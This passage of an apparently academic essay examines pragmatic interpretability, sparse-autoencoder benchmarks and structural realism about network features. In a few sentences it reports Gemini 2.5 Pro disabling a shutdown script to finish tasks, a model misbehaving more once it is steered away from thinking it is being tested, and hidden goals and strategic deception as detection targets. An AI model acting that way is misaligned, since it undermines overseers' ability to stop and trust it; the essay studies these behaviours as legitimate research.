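This research strategy contains little philosophical pragmatism, since it doesn't define truth or reality as usefulness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the post, Nanda treats truth and usefulness as separate. Objective tasks help researchers avoid fooling themselves, so usefulness on those tasks is evidence that an insight is true, but a true insight may still be of no use. The post says that even researchers with purely scientific aims should check their ideas against objective tasks.

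The strategy replaces the question of whether features are real only when researchers are deciding what to work on. A naive realist who thinks that canonical features exist but that current methods cannot find them could follow the whole programme, and so could an instrumentalist. Evidence that the programme works is therefore not evidence for Peirce's theory of meaning or Chang's theory of reality.

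### Comparisons on classification

Kantamneni and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of whether SAE latents help detect known properties. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded Gemma's activations on the last token of each text and trained classifiers on those activations, then repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

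The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied logistic regression and four other standard methods directly to the activations. For each dataset, the researchers chose the best method using validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods improved this performance.

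With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in ways that should have favoured a list of meaningful latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and gave up to half the training examples wrong labels. On average, SAEs did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

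They also tested eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, and logistic regression usually generalised better. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline changed the results considerably. An earlier report from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs after taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this approach with two baselines, the stronger of which learns which tokens to attend to:

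| SAE classifier uses | Baseline uses | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest values in the whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned attention | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text.

A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (János Kramár and others, 2025). The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They concluded that the technique did not justify the effort the field was putting into it, not that it was useless.

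These results count against using dictionaries as detectors, but less clearly against features. A feature is a direction in activation space paired with a property, and logistic regression finds such pairs too. Its success supports the idea that individual properties have readable directions, but weakens the idea that an SAE's dictionary is the best place to look for them. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a list of the model's true features might help only slightly on tasks like these. If a simple method already does well, there is little room for improvement.

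### Comparisons on steering

Steering tests whether people can use features for control. Wu, Arora and colleagues built a benchmark for it in *AxBench* (2025), which reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Researchers give a model an ordinary instruction and try to steer its answer to include a given concept, such as baseball. A language model then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't score well by producing incoherent text about the concept.

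Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, was by far the best method. It has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. But SAEs also performed worse than methods that change the model internally, including LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was partly unfair to SAEs because the latents had unreliable labels. Language models had generated the labels from texts on which each latent was active. The paper instead uses posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags by checking how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of influence on the output. They then chose a steering strength for each latent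 separately, which *AxBench* had not done.

With these changes, SAE steering scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* on several forums, though still below prompting. Dropping the test of influence on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen only because they tracked a topic tended to produce that topic when activated. This resembles the match between causes and effects that made the Arabic latent convincing, but it extends across many latents.

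The practical result is less impressive. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved on the new tags, probably because they are simpler than the old labels, and some of the gain for SAEs may have the same cause. Simpler tags can't explain the whole gain, however, because the gap between SAEs and prompting in including the concept mostly closed. The method also needs labelled posts, which could be used to build a steering vector or a probe without training an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research, not for products.

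### Finding what nobody was looking for

Dictionaries do better when researchers don't know what to look for, because training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. Nanda reports that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, even though they performed worse than probes and steering vectors when his team already knew the concept.

In one project the team supervised, two researchers used SAEs to study hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. They came across latents active on names of people and things the model had information about, and others active on unfamiliar names. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions it could answer. The search for latents did not use refusal to answer as a criterion, so this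 use was close to unplanned. Google DeepMind also credits dictionary methods with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model and with the discovery that models plan ahead.

The punctuation latent is a smaller success of the same kind. It was a bad detector of ChatGPT text, but it led Kantamneni and colleagues to a flaw in their dataset. They later reached the same conclusion without an SAE. They ran logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. The SAE still saved effort, because descriptions of its latents were already available online.

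Claims about discovery also need a baseline, which might be an afternoon spent reading the model's outputs without an SAE. Nanda and colleagues read the outputs to find out why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers clarified this in the prompt, it always complied. A fair test of SAEs would also count the hypotheses that turned out to be wrong, because published successes show that dictionaries can lead researchers to good ideas, but not how often they do.

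### What success on a proxy rules out

Joshi and colleagues object that pragmatists make the assumptions they want to avoid. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it depends on something that will still hold outside the proxy. To know that it does, researchers must rule out other internal explanations of the success that would mean failure on the goal.

The "living room" latent is a simple case. One explanation is that it tracks the English words, and another is that it tracks living rooms in any language. Call these W and L. By Bayes' rule,

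P(W | result) / P(L | result) = [P(result | W) / P(result | L)] × [P(W) / P(L)]

On English text, both explanations predict an AUC near 1, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and even a perfect score barely changes the odds. On French text, L still predicts a high AUC while W predicts one much nearer 0.5, so the observed 0.64 favours W. Joshi and colleagues say that such failures occur because the training data did not determine which feature should generalise, and that researchers who had asked this question in advance would have expected them.

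The Sonnet 4.5 result raises the same problem. Subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from treating the situation as a test, so that its usual behaviour returned. Or the vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour directly. Either could explain the rise from 0% to 8%. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, though they doubt the second explanation is right in this case.

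A related worry is that people who optimise a proxy will improve the measure but lose sight of the goal (Goodhart's law). *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the programme, calls this the programme's main risk. The post itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie. Such a detector would do well on a test full of these admissions but miss strategic deception. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, goes further, arguing that a team that measures both understanding and control ends up prioritising the measure of control.

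### The pragmatist's replies

A pragmatist can accept much of Joshi and colleagues' objection and turn it into advice about choosing tasks. If two explanations make the same prediction about a proxy, the proxy is a poor one, and researchers should find a task on which the predictions differ. Translating the texts into French was such a task. For Sonnet, researchers could subtract the vector in situations that nobody would mistake for a test. If the vector causes misbehaviour directly, the model should behave badly there too.

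This also answers part of Yogesh's complaint, because a proxy task can test understanding. The post describes an exercise in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. A team could do well without being able to control the model.

Goodhart's law applies just as much to reverse engineering without a specified task. Reconstruction error and sparsity are proxies for finding a network's features, and optimising them can cause feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead.

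Nor does every task require researchers to rule out every rival. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that different uses need different amounts of identification. Suppose a linear classifier scores an activation x by w·x, and someone replaces the coordinates x with a remixed version Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. The weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give exactly the same scores, since

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·x

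A person who only wants to classify texts does not need to know which coordinates are the network's own. Steering may require knowing only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, but changing one stored fact without changing the others requires knowing the individual coordinates. A pragmatist will take this as support for pragmatism, because the task determines which differences between descriptions matter.

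The charge of impatience is harder to answer. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers who follow their curiosity to check after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, whether their findings help with any task, and to move on if they don't. Some uses take longer to appear. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text, with later improvements to a different family of language models. Even the Sonnet work began with curiosity about what would happen if researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. According to the post, the leader of that team finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. The fourth criterion therefore creates a tension for any pragmatist, because researchers can't set a deadline for unplanned uses.

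Peirce's version of pragmatism handles Joshi and colleagues' objection best because it counts possible consequences as well as observed ones. Two explanations that agree on every test so far but differ on French text, or on a future model's behaviour, differ in meaning. A follower of Peirce must therefore care which is true, and the answer is a claim about what the network would do, whether or not anyone checks. Pragmatists and realists agree on this but disagree about descriptions that no input or edit could distinguish. A naive realist still expects one of these descriptions to be the network's own, while a pragmatist sees only a choice of coordinates.

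## Structural realism about the geometry of activations

A pragmatist sees only a choice of coordinates between the script and register directions, a and r, and their mixtures, u and v. A structural realist concludes that only what the two descriptions share is real in the network, including the plane that contains all four directions and the distances between activations in that plane.

### Worrall and the survival of Fresnel's equations

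John Worrall brought structural realism into current philosophy of science in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains, he wanted to do justice to two opposing arguments. According to the no-miracles argument, the success of science is a reason to think its theories are approximately true. According to the pessimistic induction, scientists have abandoned many successful theories, along with the things those theories described, so they will probably abandon today's theories too.

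Worrall's main example was light. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all space. He worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Let i be the angle at which a ray arrives and t the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. For one of the two polarisations of light,

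reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = tan(i − t) / tan(i + t)

James Clerk Maxwell's later theory treats light as a wave in an electromagnetic field and does not need an elastic solid. In it, "amplitude" refers to the strength of a field instead of the movement of the ether, but the same equation follows.

Worrall concluded that the continuity between the theories was one of "form or structure, not of content". Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about how the quantities depend on one another. Structural realists, who believe only in the relations a theory describes, can explain its success without expecting its account of what exists to last.

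Dictionaries of features differ from theories of light in that several compete at once, and none has replaced the others. But the encyclopedia mentions David Glick's argument that the structural realist's reply also works for theories that people hold at the same time. For features, this would mean using several dictionaries and believing only the relations they have in common.

### The epistemic and ontic versions

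Worrall did not make clear whether relations are all people can know or all that exists. James Ladyman separated the two claims in 1998.

Epistemic structural realism is the view that unobservable objects exist and have natures of their own, but that science reveals only the relations among them. Some of its defenders think we can know the properties of things but not the individuals that have them. Others think we also cannot know intrinsic properties, which are those a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap held that science reveals only the logical form of the relations. The Newman objection is that this view is trivial.

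Ontic structural realism is a claim about what exists. In its strongest form, the claim is that only relations exist fundamentally and there are no individual objects. Votsis (2012), in *How not to be a Realist*, calls this Ladyman's "no objects view" and says that all ontic structural realists reject at least one traditional claim about objects. French and Ladyman (2003), in *Remodelling structural realism*, describe their aim as reconceptualising objects in structural terms. Steven French has since defended eliminating objects across the sciences. Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), treat objects as practical devices people use to find their way around and build approximate models. Michael Esfeld's more moderate version keeps objects but gives them no properties beyond their relations.

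Ladyman thought the epistemic version did too little to answer the pessimistic induction. Its defenders still believe in the entities of the original theory and merely pick them out by description, so they still have a problem if scientists later reject those entities. The relations he had in mind are modal, meaning they cover what would happen as well as what does happen. For a network, modal relations include how editing an activation would change the output.

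Talking about structure does not make someone a realist. French and Ladyman (2011) point out in *In defence of ontic structural realism* that the structuralist tradition includes anti-realists and empiricists. A researcher can compare the geometry of two networks and remain an instrumentalist.

### Structure as what survives a transformation

Many structural realists use a set-theoretic notion of structure, as Frigg and Votsis (2011) note in a survey. A structure in this sense is a collection of things with relations defined on them. Activations stand in an unlimited number of relations, so a structural realist must say which ones count.

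In physics, Hermann Weyl and Max Born took invariance under the relevant transformations as the mark of what is objective. For example, rotating a map's axes changes the coordinates of places but not the distances between them, so the distances are features of the land, while the coordinates depend on the choice of axes. The transformations must form a group: doing nothing counts as one of them, each can be undone by a transformation in the group, and doing two in a row gives a transformation that is also in the group.

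The same method applies to activations, or to the lists of feature strengths that describe them. Three groups are common:

| Changes treated as mere redescription | What survives | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the coordinates and rescaling each one | Each axis as a line; which coordinates are zero | Angles and distances |
| Rotation | Lengths, angles and distances | The axes; how many coordinates are zero |
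| Any invertible linear map | Sums; the dimension of a subspace; what a linear classifier can separate | Angles, distances and axes |

An invertible linear map multiplies each activation by a matrix whose effect another matrix can undo.

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, about 0.71. Rotating both by 90° gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and leaves the cosine unchanged. Tripling the first coordinate of each original vector gives (3, 0) and (3, 1) and raises the cosine to 3/√10, about 0.95. Subtracting the second coordinate of each original vector from its first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Invertible linear maps can give these two vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

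So the similarity of 0.71 is real structure if only rotations count as redescription, but an artifact of the coordinates if stretches also count. Every map in the table preserves sums, however, so if the activation for a blue square is the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "square", the transformed activation is the sum of the transformed vectors.

The choice of group also affects how much structural realism differs from naive realism. Structural realists who allow only reordering and rescaling still treat each feature as a line in activation space, and disagree with naive realists about little more than names and units. Those who allow rotations of the feature strengths count only the subspace containing the features as real, not the individual features.

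### Inner products and linear CKA

For rotation, one table of numbers captures everything that survives. Given n activations, let K be the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ. The entries on the diagonal are squared lengths, and the rest give the distances, because

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Two sets of activations in the same space have the same K exactly when some rotation, possibly with a reflection, turns one set into the other. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* expresses the structuralist idea behind such comparisons, which is that the representation is the pattern of similarities among the vectors, and the vectors are only its coordinates. Because K has one row per input, researchers can also compare networks with different numbers of neurons.

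A common score for this comparison is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks, subtract the average activation in each, and compute the matrices K and L. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

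Suppose one network places four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another stretches the first axis threefold. The inner products of the first corner with all four are 2, 0, 0 and −2 in the square, and 10, 8, −8 and −10 after the stretch. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so one row is enough to compute the score:

CKA = (20 + 0 + 0 + 20) / √(8 × 328) ≈ 0.78

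Rotating the square instead would give a score of 1. Stretching it gives 0.78, even though a linear classifier can separate exactly the same groups of corners before and after the stretch. The lower score therefore reflects a difference between the two networks that linear CKA counts as structure, not a loss of information that a linear classifier could use.

### Choosing the group

The network's own arithmetic gives one reason for choosing a particular group of transformations. If the next step multiplies an activation by a matrix, researchers can apply any invertible linear map to the activation and adjust the matrix to compensate, as with the weights of a linear classifier. The map then changes the coordinates but not what the network computes. Many language models, however, first rescale each activation to a standard length. A rotation preserves length and a stretch does not, so researchers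 can compensate for the rotation in the weights but generally not for the stretch. At a layer whose neurons set negative values to zero, they generally can't compensate even for a rotation. Such neurons turn (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if someone first rotates (1, −1) by 45° to (√2, 0), the neurons leave it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). At such a layer, researchers can in general compensate only for reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

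This is a principled reason because it concerns changes that affect no output. It also implies that the right group differs from site to site. But it shows only that some coordinates are arbitrary, and structural realists need more than that. If a rotation R moves both the activations and the Arabic direction, the strength along the direction stays the same, since (Rx)·(Ra) = x·a. So a naive realist can accept the symmetry and still hold that the feature is real.

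To give up individual features, structural realists must also claim that replacing a and r with u and v, without moving the activations, changes only the description. That is true if inner products among activations are the only relations that count. But if a later layer's output depends on the strength along a and not on r, that dependence is also a relation, and it distinguishes a from u. The more relations someone counts, the fewer transformations preserve them all, so a structural realist who counts the relations in the whole network may still be committed to particular directions.

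The choice also affects whether different networks seem to share a structure. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks converge on a shared model of reality, even when some train on images and others on text. Part of their evidence was that vision and language models tend to give matching images and captions the same nearest neighbours. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* reports a larger test by Koepke and colleagues (2026), in which agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 samples to about 0.001 with about 15 million.

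With few candidates, models that agree only on broad categories will often pick the same neighbour because nothing else is close. Agreement between two vision models of different sizes stayed stable as the number of candidates grew, so the measure was not at fault. A structural realist can still say that vision and language models share a structure, but only if broad categories count as structure and the exact neighbours don't have to match.

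### The structural reading of identifiability

Joshi and colleagues suggest another way to choose the group, by letting the evidence determine it. An identifiability theorem states which hidden variables people can recover from data, often up to reordering and rescaling. Many researchers assume that these variables are the true factors that generated the data. Joshi and colleagues call this assumption platonic and offer a structural reading instead. On their reading, people recover an equivalence class under a group of transformations, and they know only what all its members share. A particular set of variables is a convenient choice of coordinates, like choosing Cartesian or polar coordinates to describe the same geometry.

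Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals such as voices in a recording, shows how data can determine the group. Suppose the original signals are independent and have equal spread. If they all follow a normal distribution, any rotation gives another set of independent signals with the same distribution, so we cannot tell from the data which set is the original. If at most one is normal, independence fixes the signals up to order and scale. Joshi and colleagues note that ICA does not require hidden variables, because one can define it as a search for the most independent projections of the data.

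New kinds of variation can also make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. The method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, but it can if they sometimes change independently and its other assumptions hold.

This gives structural realists a good reason for choosing a group, but only as an account of what people know, because collecting better pairs of texts would change the group without changing the network. Joshi and colleagues accept this limit and describe identifiability as agnostic about what ultimately exists, which puts them closer to epistemic than to ontic structural realism. Their reading also leaves room for naive realism. If the evidence fixed every feature up to order and scale, it would fix a unique list of directions, which would satisfy a naive realist.

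Joshi and colleagues think that research on identifiability already fits structural realism better than platonism. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, the 2025 review that defined eliminative structuralism, found no structural realism in the five machine-learning papers it analysed. The reviewer classified each paper by whether it treated parts of a network as existing independently, whether it treated structure as discovered or imposed, and whether it treated any discovered structure as an empirical or a mathematical pattern. The reviewer labelled three papers structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience for their own purposes, one eliminative structuralism, and one non-eliminative structuralism.

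This is weak evidence about the field. One person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because non-specialists could understand them. All five date from 2016 to 2020, before the main work on SAEs. The labels also matter, because the review's definition of eliminative structuralism, on which only structures exist, is close to French's version of structural realism.

### What could stay hidden in a readable network

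Physicists know electrons only through their effects, so it makes sense to suppose that electrons have a nature beyond those effects. A researcher with a network's weights, however, can read every number in the network. Someone who can only send questions to a company's model is in a position more like the physicist's, but would no longer be if the company published the weights. An epistemic structural realist about features must say what would remain unknown even to someone who has the weights.

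Meaning is one candidate for what structure leaves out. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle. Moving every day one place along would preserve all the distances, so the distances alone do not determine which position is Monday. But the word "Monday" produces an activation at one of these positions, and moving an activation there may make the model write "Monday". Once these relations to inputs and outputs count as part of the structure, the structure distinguishes Monday's position from the others. Someone can still ask whether that position means Monday or is merely correlated with it, but answering that requires a theory of meaning rather than access to something hidden in the network.

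Holism about meaning is one such theory. It holds that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models fit holism because they place words with similar meanings close together. SAE features seem to suggest a different picture, in which the meaning of "king" comes from combining features such as masculine, royal and leader.

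Grindrod replies that the pieces used to rebuild something need not be parts of its meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical and could be reused to rebuild other words, but no column would carry part of a meaning. He also examines the latents active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One latent for forms of "grow" supplies most of the meaning by itself, while another marks the "-ing" ending. He concludes that features are further items in the same network of similarities as words, rather than parts of the words' meanings.

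Grindrod's argument requires features to be countable. There is always a third direction between any two, and he doubts that infinitely many features could form a network of connected nodes. He relies on the intuition that no meaningful feature lies halfway between salt and air conditioning. Structural realists do not need features to be countable, because distances are as well defined among all the points of a circle as among seven of them. They do need to be careful with his measure of sameness, on which two spaces capture the same meaning to the extent that words have the same nearest neighbours. Stretching a space can change which neighbour is nearest, so holists also have to choose a group of transformations. Grindrod argues only that holism is compatible with the SAE results, since a person who rejects holism could accept them too.

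The other candidate for a hidden nature is individual identity. Perhaps a and r are the network's own features and u and v are not, even though no evidence could show this. This is harder to believe of a network than of an electron, because researchers can know the network's weights, activations and training history. If any of these marked out a and r as the network's own features, the fact would not be hidden. If none did, the fact would make no difference to what the network does.

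It may be better to deny that relations and natures are so sharply separate. Chakravartty (2016), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, identifies structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to relate to one another in particular ways. On this account, someone who learns how a change along a affects the output has learned about a causal property of the activations, and no deeper nature has to lie behind it. Chakravartty presents this view as an alternative to epistemic and ontic structural realism that draws on both.

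### Relations and the things they relate

The standard objection to eliminating objects is that relations need things to relate. One person cannot be taller than another if there are no people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen adds that without objects nothing would distinguish a physical structure from a purely mathematical one.

One reply is that people can study a relation without considering what stands in it. They know that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C, whatever A, B and C are. This supports the idea that relations can be understood on their own, but not that a relation can hold in the world when nothing stands in it.

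Ladyman and Ross suggest instead that the things related may always be further structures, with no lowest level. That reply is less convincing for a neural network, because its computation has a lowest level, the numbers in its weights and activations. The hardware that implements these numbers makes no difference to which features the network has.

Esfeld's moderate version avoids the objection by keeping the objects and removing only their intrinsic properties. He then has to explain how objects without intrinsic properties can be distinct. Simon Saunders offers an answer for two electrons in a state where they have the same properties and the only fact about their spins is that they are opposite. Neither electron can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two. A similar argument applies to the circle of days. Every position has the same pattern of distances to the others, but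 each is some distance from the other six and no distance from itself, so there must be seven.

The objection is less serious for features than for physics as a whole, because the relations hold between things we can identify. Distances hold between activations, and causal relations connect activations to inputs and outputs. A structural realist can therefore deny that features are individual objects while accepting that activations exist. This position is ontic structural realism about features only, not about what the world fundamentally contains.

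To answer a possible objection that this is just ordinary realism about activations, the structural realist needs relations that persist when the particular activations change, as Fresnel's equations did when physicists abandoned the ether. One way to look for such relations is to retrain the network with a new random seed. This changes practically every activation vector, but a structural realist expects distances or subspaces to recur even where individual latents do not.

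## Stable subspaces and unstable features across training runs

A simpler experiment retrains the SAE on the same network and text, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. If the network has one canonical set of features and SAEs can find it, every run should return the same directions. Structural realists of either kind need only the subspaces to recur.

### How many latents two seeds share

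Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this experiment on several language models. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired latents across dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

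Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful, so a latent that people can describe well won't necessarily appear in another dictionary. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell which texts activated the latent about 87% of the time. The latent's partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated description.

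Agreement between training runs fell when the SAE's dictionary was larger or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise the sum of the latent values agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima. In the conference version, they add that TopK may increase the disagreement because its selection of latents changes abruptly (Paulo and Belrose, 2026).

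Too little training data may also explain some of the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the directions have stabilized.

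### Different directions in the same space

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same space. Suppose one consists of the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other of

d₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, d₂ = (−1, 2, 2)/3, d₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3

These directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between one of them and an axis is just the matching coordinate, which is either 2/3 or −1/3. No pair exceeds 0.67, so at a cutoff of 0.7 the dictionaries share nothing. But both span the whole three-dimensional space. For example,

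(1, 0, 0) = (2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃)/3

Any comparison of the two subspaces will find them identical.

At a cutoff of 0.65, all three directions would match an axis, so a count of shared latents means little without its cutoff. The count jumps this much because there are only three dimensions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

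One dictionary can be better than the other. Rebuilding (1, 0, 0) takes one latent with the axes but three with the other dictionary, and one of those three needs a negative value, which a standard SAE does not allow. If most activations lie along the axes, training will favour the axes. If the activations spread evenly in every direction, neither dictionary has an advantage, and the seed can determine which one the SAE learns.

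### Ninety-six dictionaries on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked whether something like this happens in a real model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE and varied only the starting weights.

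For each latent in one dictionary, the researchers checked whether each of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries (91 or more) had a match and unstable if at most 5% (4 or fewer) did. This rule lets several latents match the same latent in another dictionary, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave almost the same results.

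About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable, though the paper's tables differ slightly (52% and 10% in one place, 45% and 8% in another). The remaining 38% to 47% recurred in some runs but not others.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable there, although a language model could still describe many of the latents convincingly. The stable features in the trained model therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, not just what an SAE finds in any network.

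Unstable features tended to track spelling. Typical descriptions were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el". Stable features included ones for the phrase "so as to" and for words meaning peace and calm. In a test with 50 features of each kind, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

### The stable features carry most of the signal

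To find out which features matter, the researchers set some latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then replaced the original activation in GPT-2 with this reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one.

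Even with this allowance, removing unstable features did little harm, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more. This is a problem for the view that individual directions are mostly arbitrary, because the directions that recur across independent runs matter most for reconstruction and prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. But some of its features drifted during that training towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions still help with reconstruction.

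### The subspaces that unstable features fill

Gerasimov and colleagues then measured the effective rank of the unstable features as a group, which estimates how many dimensions their directions fill. Unstable features filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while equally large samples of stable features filled about 80%.

Next they found that the dimensions that best summarise the unstable features of one dictionary summarise those of another almost as well. A classifier trained to pick out the unstable directions in one dictionary also worked about as well on other dictionaries. The individual unstable features therefore differ between runs but lie in largely the same subspace.

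This is good evidence for a shared region, but the region is large. Even the lower figure, 59%, is about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction. The regions occupied by stable and unstable features must also overlap considerably, since 59% and 80% add up to more than the whole space. The result would be more striking for a structural realist if each group of interchangeable features filled its own plane or other small subspace.

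The researchers tested the proposed mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the subspace much better than chance.

A naive realist can also cite this experiment, because the 20 features were individual directions by construction, even though the SAEs failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of them by adding the SAE's reconstruction error back to suitable latents and looking for clusters. This worked only because they knew how many features to look for, and they don't claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. But it shows that unstable latents and a stable subspace are compatible with a definite list of features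 that the method missed.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Individual directions are harder to defend when a concept varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026) examines concept manifolds, curved sets of activations along which one concept changes gradually. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days, colours and temperatures form such manifolds. Moving an activation from Wednesday's position towards Thursday's changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the manifold's shape affects the model's output.

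A few latents can describe such a shape, but the five kinds of SAE the researchers trained typically used many more latents than the shape has dimensions. Each latent covered a stretch of the curve, and the stretches overlapped. With calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself.

The researchers argue that this explains much of the instability across seeds, since a curve can be divided into overlapping stretches in many equally good ways. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from how latents cover curves within a single dictionary, not from comparing seeds.

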